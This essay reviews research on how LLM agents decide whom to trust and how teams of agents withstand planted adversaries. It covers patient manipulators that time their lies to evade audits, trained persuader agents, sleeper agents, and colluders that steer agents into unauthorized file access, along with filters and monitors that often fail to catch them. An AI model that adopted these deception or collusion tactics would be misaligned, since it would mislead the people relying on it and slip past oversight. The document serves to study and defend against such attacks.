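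Postponing checks can also make deliveries take longer. When the false obstacles sealed off delivery points, fleets of six or nine robots finished sooner if they inspected immediately. The travel figures favour the selective method somewhat, since they leave out inspections after the last delivery. Every reported obstacle was false, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a mix of true and false reports.

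### Which teammates language models check

In the warehouse, a map shows which claims matter. To choose which peers to check, an agent has to rely on their past behaviour. Chen's escape-room game tests how language models do this. Three agents running on the same model play a series of games with a scripted teammate, D. Each agent starts every game with four coins, spends one per check, and keeps the rest as its score if it survives an escape.

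The agents can see who has endorsed an answer to each puzzle, but not the answer itself. They therefore learn of D's mistakes only when a check produces a conflicting answer or a password fails.

Models vary widely in general caution. Comparing each model with a version that has no memory of earlier games separates this caution from trust. The table shows the average number of checks per game. Its last two columns combine all the conditions in which D sometimes failed.

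| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in first game only | Survival rate | Share of deaths from indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 84% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 83% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 75% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 44% | 99% |

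The first four models made roughly 60–85% fewer checks when D was always right. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checks much less, and the small drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance.

After D failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks aimed at D from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models kept aiming about a quarter of their checks at D, which Chen describes as rechecking the whole team. That description fits only a single failure, because after D failed in the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 57%. Sonnet also made no more checks in total than it did with a perfect partner.

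Two failures in a row caused more suspicion than two failures four games apart. After the separated failures, the shares were 37% for Opus and 24% for Sonnet. Chen suggests that adjacent failures form a story about an unreliable teammate. Part of the gap for Opus may come from Chen's averaging, because three of the nine games counted for the separated failures took place before the second failure.

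Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking everyone and had the lowest score in every condition. Offering a wrong password caused 1% of its deaths, and the other 99% came from the rule that kills a random agent in any round when nobody offers a password. The experiment can't show whether heavy checking made the model hesitate or the same caution caused both. The result also depends on the game's penalty for waiting, which caused most deaths for every model.

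GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition, and only the four models in between changed order with the pattern of D's failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.79 coins per game with a reliable D but 1.92 after two early failures, while Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71. The samples were small, with five runs per model for a reliable D and ten for each pattern of failures, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic.

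### Paying for tests that change nothing

Chen's game shows how models adjust their checking, but not how much checking would have been best. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which the best amount can be calculated. In each, a model decides three times whether to rely on, test, help or replace an imperfect partner. The model receives all the relevant probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could find the best policy by working through every possible sequence of events.

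In one scenario, the partner can do three jobs, and only the first and last are the same kind of work. If the partner succeeds at the first, giving it the last job costs 3.18 on average, less than the 3.50 charged for a guaranteed backup. If it fails at the first, the average cost rises to 5.88, so the backup is better. The result of the middle job should not affect this choice, because success at one kind of work is no evidence about the other.

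The table shows how often each of seven models made the best choice at all three stages. The next two columns cover scenarios where the model could buy a test before starting work, and the last covers scenarios where accepting a higher immediate cost to learn about a partner was worthwhile.

| Model | Best choice at every stage | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Chose to learn when worthwhile (of 15) |
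|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

Of the 108 needless tests, 61 could not have reduced later losses. Others reduced them by less than the test cost. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later losses by only 0.046.

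Agents can also learn about partners through their work together, without buying a test. In a route-planning scenario, reserving routes from two advisers costs slightly less at first than relying on one (1.837 against 1.860), but the agent learns only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, and it costs less over all three decisions (8.68 against 9.28). In seven pairs of matched scenarios, Sonnet 5 bought a worthwhile test every time but never chose to learn through the work.

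Poor estimates of the partner's reliability don't explain most of these mistakes. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but made three new mistakes, and Haiku 4.5 corrected six but made five new ones. The models needed help working out what a test was worth.

### A peer that waits for the right moment

The partners in both experiments were unreliable but not strategic. Chen chose in advance which games D would fail in, and Chu and Huang's partners followed probabilities set out in the scenario. None of these partners could notice that an agent had stopped checking and respond by lying.

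Suppose a fifth of an agent's peers are manipulative, and the agent expects manipulators to lie half the time. After a peer makes ten true claims in a row, the agent's estimate of the probability that this peer is manipulative falls from 20% to about 0.02%. The peer then makes a claim that would cost the agent 1,000 coins if it were false. The agent puts its expected loss at no more than 0.24 coins, so it doesn't spend a coin on checking.

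But a patient manipulator would also have told the truth ten times. If all the manipulators are patient, the record doesn't help identify them. The chance that this peer is manipulative is still 20%, and if it lies now, the expected loss is 200 coins.

One remedy is to limit how far trust can grow. If the agent never lets its estimated chance of a lie fall below 1%, a one-coin check is worthwhile for any claim that could cost it more than about 100 coins. But a manipulator that knows this rule can repeatedly tell lies that cost the agent 99 coins each, and the agent never finds out if they leave no visible damage.

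A minimum rate of random checks closes this gap. If the agent checks 5% of the smaller claims regardless of the peer's record, it catches a persistent liar on the twentieth lie on average. The 19 successful lies cost it about 1,900 coins, but without random checks the losses would have no limit. The checks cost only 0.05 coins per claim, and the agent also learns from them whether its trust is still justified.

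A low minimum rate is poor protection against a peer that needs to lie only once, since a 5% rate misses that lie 95% of the time. To deter such a peer, the checking rate has to rise with the gain from lying. If a liar loses 100 coins when caught, the inspection game formula gives a required rate of 9% for a lie that gains 10 coins, 50% for one that gains 100, and 91% for one that gains 1,000. If a tenth of claims offer a gain of 100 coins and the rest offer 10, matching the rate to the gain means checking about 13% of all claims, while a single rate for every claim would have to be 50%.

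*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for strategic agents, but leaves open how to extend them to noisy or partial checks.

*Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025) models a government administrator funding an agency that may divert the money. In the model, occasional audits continue indefinitely. A clean audit raises the administrator's confidence to the level where preventing diversion is only just worth the cost of auditing. Confidence then stays there, because a strategic agency doesn't divert money when it expects an audit. But an administrator who starts out more confident than this never audits, and accepts the loss if the agency turns out to be dishonest.

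### Learning whom to trust

Language models can learn to use a peer's record, but this exposes them to the same betrayal. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model four peers' answers to five earlier questions. The model first summarized each peer's reliability without seeing the current question, then answered that question using the summary and the peers' new answers. Zhou and colleagues separated the stages because small models that saw everything at once mostly ignored the history.

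The history didn't include the correct answers, so the model had to judge from its own knowledge who had been right. After training, Qwen 3 4B identified the reliable peer at least 97% of the time on a general-knowledge benchmark, but only about half the time on harder science questions, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The history is therefore less useful on difficult subjects, where an agent needs more help.

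In the adversarial test, one peer was always right and the other three gave subtly wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues then reversed the pattern, so the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer. The table shows the model's accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions when it saw its peers' answers but not their reasoning.

| Model | Answering alone | Using peers' records | Trusted peer turns wrong |
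|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

The two models that gained most from the records also lost most when the trusted peer began to mislead them. GPT-5 mini gained less but was hardly harmed, and Zhou and colleagues think it relied more on its own judgement of the answers.

For Gemini 3 Flash, using the records beats answering alone as long as the trusted peer lies on fewer than about 22% of questions. A strategic peer could do more harm with fewer lies by saving them for the most important questions. If it lies on only 5% of questions, but each matters ten times as much as any other question, those lies affect about a third of the total stakes. That is above the 22% threshold, so Gemini would do better answering alone.

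Updating trust scores over time can limit the damage from a peer that starts to misbehave. *DynaTrust* (2026) updates trust gradually as agents interact, to defend teams against sleeper agents, which behave normally until something triggers them. It blocked more attacks than earlier defences, with fewer false alarms. However, a score can fall only after somebody notices a problem, so this approach offers little protection against a single well-timed lie.

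### Who checks the record?

A trust score can even protect a group in which most agents are manipulative, provided the scores come from outside the group. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, mostly tested teams of two honest agents and three adversaries that introduced subtle errors. A coordinator combined their answers, giving more weight to agents with higher scores. After each question, the scores changed according to

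new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a bad team answer to 1 for a good one, and the contribution measures how much the agent influenced that answer. In most of the experiments, a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, judged both. With a learning rate of 0.2, an agent that contributes half of an answer rated −1 loses 10% of its score. Ten such answers in a row would cut a starting score of 0.5 to 0.17. An honest agent that the others ignored would lose little because its contribution would be small.

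Adding the scores to the coordinator usually raised accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points, though in one case it lowered accuracy by seven. On maths word problems, a simple majority vote did better than the scores, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to errors in judging how much each agent had contributed. On multiple-choice maths and statistics questions, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were adversaries, but that is only about six points above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

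The scores depend heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B cut one team's accuracy by 54%. The judge also evaluates every team answer, so the method saves no checks. As Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge, if the judge is good enough to produce reliable scores, giving it the task directly might be simpler. The method would save checks if the judge examined only a random sample of answers, as in the defence that Abedini and colleagues tested against on-off attacks.

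Reputation also stops deterring a peer that no longer needs a good one. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site. In the paper's simulated market, GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Buyers saw a product's true quality only after paying, and their ratings could take several rounds to appear. When reputation was the only safeguard, sellers exploited its weaknesses without being told to.

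Deception fell when sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit that a buyer could claim by paying a small fee to prove the advertisement false. The deposit is at risk even on a seller's last sale, so it can deter a peer that no longer needs its reputation. The less often buyers check, the larger the deposit must be. A seller that loses its deposit still keeps the sale price, so if a lie would gain 1,000 coins and buyers challenge half of all false claims, the deposit must be 2,000 coins to remove the expected profit. If they challenge only a tenth, it must be 10,000.

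## How many planted adversaries teams of language models withstand

Researchers have also tested teams of language models by instructing some members to mislead the rest. The results look contradictory. In one experiment, a single adversary among four agents ruined the team's answers, while in another, a team withstood six adversaries among its seven agents.

Most of these tests use multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The honest agents all argue for whatever they think is right, unlike debaters in front of a judge. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues in which one adversary in a team of three lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points. In the *MADBench* benchmark itself, five agents answer factual questions using a searchable set of documents.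 A separate model, the orchestrator, then reads the five final answers and decides.

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed one adversary among three honest agents discussing exam questions from many subjects. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three on hard maths problems. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of seven on grade-school maths.

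Other experiments ask agents only to agree on a number, with no number more correct than another. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, the honest agents have to settle on a value that one of them started with. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) accepts any number that all the honest agents agree on.

The table shows the main results without any defence. The accuracy figures are averages over the honest agents.

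| Study | Task | Honest agents | Adversaries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Agents Agree?* | Agree on a number | 8 (Qwen3 14B) | 1–4 | Agreement collapses even with one adversary |
| Anand and Pappas | Agree on a number | 15 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0, 2 or 4 | Agreement in 7, 1 and 3 of ten trials |
| Ju and colleagues | Agree on a number | 3 (Qwen3.5 9B) | 1 | Agreement falls from 45.8% to 14.0% |
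| Ju and colleagues | Exam questions | 3 (Qwen3.5 9B) | 1 | Accuracy falls from 68.9% to 25.4% |
| Nilayam and colleagues | Hard maths | 2 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1 | Accuracy falls from 41.8% to 21.8% |
| Nilayam and colleagues | Hard maths | 2 (GPT-4.1) | 1 | Accuracy falls from 74.8% to 74.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Factual questions | 2 (GPT-4o) | 3 | 28.3% of the team's right answers turn wrong |
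| Liu and colleagues | Factual questions | 2 (GPT-6 Astra) | 3 | 3.3% of the team's right answers turn wrong |
| Zheng and colleagues | Grade-school maths | 1 (GPT-4o mini) | 6 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Team right on 7 to 9 of ten questions |

### What the figures count

The six adversaries in the grade-school maths experiment ran on a weaker model than the honest agent and had no instructions to mislead anyone. Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions that the weaker model tended to get wrong, yet between 63% and 71% of the seven agents' answers were correct before any discussion, depending on the shape of the network. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right at least 57% of the time. The experiment shows that a team of mediocre agents can do well on easy maths, but it gives no evidence that one honest agent can withstand six that are trying to mislead it.

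The 28.3% in *MADBench* is the share of questions that the team answered correctly without adversaries and wrongly with them, or 15 of 53. A majority vote would have been wrong whenever the three colluders stuck to the same answer. The team did much better because the orchestrator compared the agents' evidence instead of counting votes.

Liu and colleagues also found that at most 3.26% of honest agents began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, so the colluders mostly won by influencing the orchestrator rather than converting their peers. One example suggests that the figure may be too low. Asked for the highest-grossing film, three colluders named *Avengers: Endgame*. The two honest agents first gave the correct answer, *Avatar*. After reading the colluders' answers, they didn't switch to *Endgame*, but they called the evidence inconclusive or ambiguous. The orchestrator then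 sided with the majority.

When the three colluders instead tried to get a file opened or changed without permission, the same team made an unauthorized read or write in at least 96% of tasks. The rate was 49% even when the colluders were aiming only for a wrong answer, partly because the orchestrator sometimes created files that nobody had asked for.

Most failures in the number games of *Can AI Agents Agree?* were timeouts, in which the team had not finished after 50 rounds. The adversaries rarely steered the team to an invalid number. Stopping required votes from two-thirds of all agents, counting the adversaries, so with eight honest agents and four adversaries, a single hesitant honest agent could keep the game going. Even without adversaries, the models reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. A timeout can be safer than a false agreement, because the team can still fall back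 on a safe default, such as keeping the lorry parked, whereas a team that confidently agrees on "40 tonnes" will send it across the bridge.

In the exam-question debates, one of the three honest agents had instructions to be extremely suggestible, but that can't explain the whole fall to 25.4%. Even if that agent was wrong every time, the other two averaged only 38%, far below the team's 68.9% without an adversary.

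The adversary may change many of GPT-4.1's answers even though its average effect on accuracy is near zero. In a related test, Nilayam and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the adversary as well. Compared with debates without an adversary, 78 of the honest agents' answers ended wrong instead of right and another 78 ended right instead of wrong, so average accuracy stayed the same. The adversary misled agents on some problems but kept them from abandoning correct answers on others.

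### Working out the answer independently

These differences may arise because teams hold out when each agent can privately work out the answer, a form of direct check, and give way when agents can't. The number games fit this explanation because they have no answer to work out. *MADBench* fits too, since honest agents could search the documents again after hearing the colluders.

Another test in *MADBench* supports this. Liu and colleagues kept all five agents honest and planted false documents in the collections that three of them searched. The team's answer turned wrong on 60.4% of the questions, compared with 28.3% when three agents lied. Corrupting the evidence did about twice as much harm as corrupting the same number of agents, although the false documents also told the agents that read them to pass the false claim on.

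Hard maths is the first counterexample, because one adversary roughly halved the Llama agents' accuracy even though a maths problem contains everything needed to solve it. Before the debate, those agents had solved only about 44% of the problems, compared with about 76% for the GPT-4.1 agents. Being able to attempt a calculation does little to protect an agent that often gets it wrong.

Agents can be misled even when a calculation is easy to check. In a debate that Ju and colleagues reproduce, the question was what Python returns for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4. All three honest agents had correctly answered 10, but the adversary claimed that the sum was 12. One honest agent then switched to 12 and said it agreed with the adversary's calculation. It was one of the neutral agents, not the suggestible one. The instructions limited each argument to three sentences, which may have discouraged agents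 from redoing their work.

The same adversary also misled honest agents on types of questions it had not been trained on. Honest agents' accuracy fell from 74.8% to 22.3% on logic questions, which state all the facts needed to answer them, and from 84.0% to 33.7% on medical licensing questions, which also require memorized knowledge. The adversary reduced the number of right answers by 70% in logic but only 60% in medicine, the reverse of what the explanation predicts.

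A narrower version of the explanation is still possible. Checks may be more likely to succeed on questions that agents can solve by themselves, but the effective checking probability q stays low if agents accept a peer's working without redoing it.

### Stronger models, better liars and better positions

Stronger models did much better in *MADBench*. Three colluders turned 28.3% of right answers wrong with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5, and 3.3% (two questions out of 61) with GPT-6 Astra. The colluders and the orchestrator ran on the same model as the honest agents, so the improvement could come from more careful honest agents, a better orchestrator, or colluders that lied less readily.

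How well a model cooperates is a poor guide to how well it resists an adversary. Ju and colleagues ran their number game on six other models, five of which agreed more than 92% of the time without an adversary. With one adversary, the agreement rate for those five ranged from 21% for Qwen2.5 32B to 75% for Gemma 3 12B.

The adversary's skill greatly affected the honest agents' accuracy. In the exam-question debates, an untrained adversary running on a small model reduced their accuracy from 68.9% to 61.0%. After training in persuasion, the same model reduced accuracy to 31.9%, or to 25.4% when it also used a second model to predict which of several messages would work best. Five earlier attacks that Ju and colleagues reproduced reduced accuracy to between 42.8% and 60.1%. In all these teams, one in four agents was an adversary, so the fraction of unskilled adversaries a team can withstand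 is a poor guide to the fraction of skilled ones it can withstand.

Nilayam and colleagues found no such pattern when they varied the adversary's message from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. Across these messages, an honest agent ended up wrong on 5% to 10% of the problems initially answered correctly, with no consistent trend. The honest agents ran on GPT-4.1, and the researchers note that the adversary's mistakes were easy to check, so better arguments could still have a large effect.

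An adversary also does more damage from a central position. In a version of the number game with five honest agents in a star, an adversary at the hub cut agreement from 24% to 2%. When the adversary was at the edge and the hub was honest, agreement was slightly higher with the adversary (88%) than without it (80%). Abedini and colleagues likewise found that attackers were most successful at the hub.

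An agent also has more influence when it speaks last. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams of honest agents in which some had read a false passage. When one agent in three was misinformed, a peer that disagreed with it adopted its answer 24–62% of the time if the misinformed agent spoke last in each round, but at most 17% if it spoke first. When the last speaker's conclusion became the team's decision, speaking last could also let the misinformed agent decide for the team.

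The number of adversaries had a less regular effect. In *MADBench*, one, two and three colluding adversaries turned 14.8%, 17.0% and 28.3% of right answers wrong. When each adversary chose its own wrong answer, the figures were 7.6%, 11.3% and 11.3%. A lone adversary has nobody to collude with, so 14.8% and 7.6% should be nearly the same. They differ by only four questions, which may reflect chance or the wording of the instructions. With three adversaries, the difference is nine questions, so collusion probably helps.

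In the number game, adding honest agents didn't raise agreement in teams with one adversary. The adversary reduced agreement within 20 rounds from 56% to 23% with four honest agents, and from 49% to 23% with eight. Longer discussion didn't eliminate the adversary's effect. After 50 rounds, 62–66% of the teams with an adversary had still not agreed, compared with 35–48% of the others. In *MADBench*, the colluders' success rate was 28% after one round of debate, 27% after two and 33% after three.

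### Filtering messages

Ju and colleagues tested several defences against the same trained adversary in the exam-question debates. They adapted the first three from earlier work.

| Defence | Accuracy without adversary | Accuracy with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Ignore the least supported dissenting answer | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Ignore peers less confident than oneself | 67.9% | 32.3% |
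| Ignore a reply that scores below one's own | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Train agents to resist the adversary | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Ignoring the least supported answer is a form of corroboration, and it works best while the adversary is alone. Once the adversary convinces one honest agent, two agents support the false answer. The misled agent may then treat its honest peers as the dissenters and ignore one of them.

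A similar filter works far better when agents only have to agree on a number. In Anand and Pappas's version, each agent discards the n highest and n lowest values it receives, where n is the number of adversaries. With two or four adversaries, this raised agreement from 10–30% to 100%. It takes no extra calls to a language model. Agreement was still 100% when agents discarded six values from each end while facing four or fewer adversaries, so they don't need to know the exact number of adversaries.

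These adversaries were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the ends of the range, and nobody had told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade it by naming values between those of the honest agents. In the number game that Ju and colleagues ran, a similar filter raised agreement from 30% to 66% against an adversary that chose positions at random, but only from 14% to 23% against the trained adversary.

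The filter also cannot distinguish true reports from false ones. Suppose three agents at the bridge correctly report 30 tonnes, the five uninformed agents guess 50, and the two liars say 40. Discarding the two highest and two lowest values removes two of the three true reports and neither lie.

The confidence-based defence comes from Zheng and colleagues, whose original version was far more successful. They used each agent's internal activations to estimate how likely its answer was to be correct, and let more confident agents influence the rest. The team of seven agents got all ten maths questions right in every network, even though six of them had started out wrong. But those six were making honest mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues had trained the estimator on answers already marked right or wrong. The method also requires access to the activations of every agent, including the adversaries.

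When agents stated their own confidence instead, the team was right on only two to four of ten safety questions. Ju and colleagues used the probability that each model assigned to its own answer. This is harder to fake than a stated number, but it raised accuracy under attack only to 32.3%.

The third filter in the table follows Self-Anchored Consensus, in which a language model scores each reply for reliability and an agent can ignore a peer whose reply scores lower than its own. In the number game, this took 12 scoring calls per round on top of the three replies. It reduced agreement from 45.8% to 25.1% when there was no adversary, and did not improve agreement when there was one.

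A persuasive lie can have support, confidence and apparent reliability, and none of these filters looks for evidence outside the discussion. Reading the whole transcript didn't solve the problem either. Ju and colleagues had a language model examine each finished debate and name the adversary if it found one. It identified the trained adversary in only 13.0% of debates, and when there was no adversary, it accused somebody in 20.5%. An honest group that used this monitor to decide whom to check would waste many of its checks.

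### Changing the agents

Training the honest agents produced the best result in the table. Ju and colleagues compared each agent's replies under attack with its answer to the same question, at the same stage, in a debate without the adversary. They then trained the model to prefer replies that gave the same answer. The trained agents kept nearly all their accuracy against the adversary. Against the strongest of the earlier attacks, they scored 68.1%, up from 42.8% before training. They need no extra model calls once trained.

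This training teaches agents to resist persuasion, not to check answers, because they never learn which answer is true. An agent that was wrong without the adversary learns to keep its wrong answer. The training could therefore have the same drawback as stubbornness, although accuracy without an adversary rose slightly, which suggests that ordinary debate still worked. Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary against the hardened agents or test whether an honest agent with the right answer could still persuade a mistaken majority.

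Mixing different models can also protect a team. Nilayam and colleagues started with two honest Llama agents and a Llama adversary, then replaced one honest agent with gpt-oss-120b. Among problems that both honest agents had solved at the start, the share on which at least one of them ended up wrong fell from 30.8% to 6.1%. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the same change reduced the share from 9.1% to 5.4% on hard maths and from 7.3% to 2.6% on science problems.

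The improvement may not be due entirely to diversity. The new agent was much better at maths than the Llama agent it replaced, and its own answers count towards the result. A fairer test would swap in a different model of equal ability.

The new model could also be the adversary. The table shows the final accuracy of the original model's agents when a different model replaces one of the three. The swap improves expected accuracy only if the probability that the new model is adversarial is below the value in the last column.

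| Original team | No swap | Honest newcomer | Adversarial newcomer | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard maths | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, grade-school maths | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 34% |

Nilayam and colleagues give much higher break-even values of 98%, 88% and 77%, which they base on the share of the agents' answer changes that were harmful rather than on final accuracy. In the all-Llama team, 89% of changes were already harmful, so an adversary could hardly raise that share. But the adversary made the agents change their answers more than three times as often, which lowered accuracy. For the small models, the swap lowers expected accuracy if the newcomer is adversarial more than about a third of the time.

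### Verifiers and warnings

Becker and colleagues tested two less computationally demanding defences on teams of three, using three open models and questions on common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement. In one, a verifier agent added one reply per debate, listing unsupported claims just before the team voted. With one misinformed agent in the team, the verifier changed between 2% and 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy. On the moral questions, it lowered accuracy by seven or eight percentage points for two of the three models.

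Becker and colleagues blame the timing, since the verifier's output came after the agents had stated their solutions. Jamshidi's verifier had more success, but that system could also exclude unreliable agents. A list of doubtful claims may have little effect if the system doesn't have to act on it.

The other defence, which required no additional replies, was a single sentence warning agents that the extra information they had received might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 percentage points, with a clear improvement in eight of the nine combinations of model and subject. When only one agent had read it, the warning helped in fewer cases because the other two usually outvoted that agent. The warning did no measurable harm when the passage was true.

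A warning that gives agents a reason to doubt each other can do more harm than the one Becker and colleagues used, which told agents to doubt a document. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Qwen3 14B teams without adversaries reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when their instructions didn't mention adversaries, but in only 59.1% when the instructions said there might be some.

Becker and colleagues also compared debate with a separate vote, in which three copies of the model answered independently and the majority answer won. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the separate vote, and it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse on moral questions. With two or three misinformed agents, debate that ended in a vote was up to 24 points better than the separate vote, though not for every model and subject. Debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while the separate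 vote used 900 to 4,800. When most of a team is well informed, using about ten times as many tokens for discussion seems to add no protection.

### Varying checks and adversaries together

None of these experiments varied both how much honest agents checked and how many adversaries they faced. Liu and colleagues varied the number of adversaries but not the amount of checking. Ju and colleagues compared defences in their debates, but always with one adversary. Anand and Pappas varied the number of adversaries with and without a filter, but the filter compares numbers with one another, not with the truth.

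Becker and colleagues came closest to measuring how checking changes the number of adversaries a team can withstand. They tested their warning in teams of three with either one or all three agents misinformed, but they only compared having the warning with not having it, and did not measure how much extra checking it caused. They tested the verifier with only one misinformed agent. Because their agents were misinformed rather than malicious, the agents had no reason to adapt their arguments or hide their mistakes.

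Without such an experiment, it is hard to tell checking from stubbornness. In *MADBench*, an honest agent that copied one peer at random would have picked a colluder three times out of four. Only 3.26% of initially correct agents switched to a wrong answer, which is the rate expected if they copied a random peer about 4% of the time. The other 96% of the time, they may have searched the documents successfully or just been reluctant to change their answers.

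The benchmark limited each agent to one search of its documents before the debate and one in each round. Varying both this limit and the number of colluders would show how many extra searches it takes to offset one more colluder.
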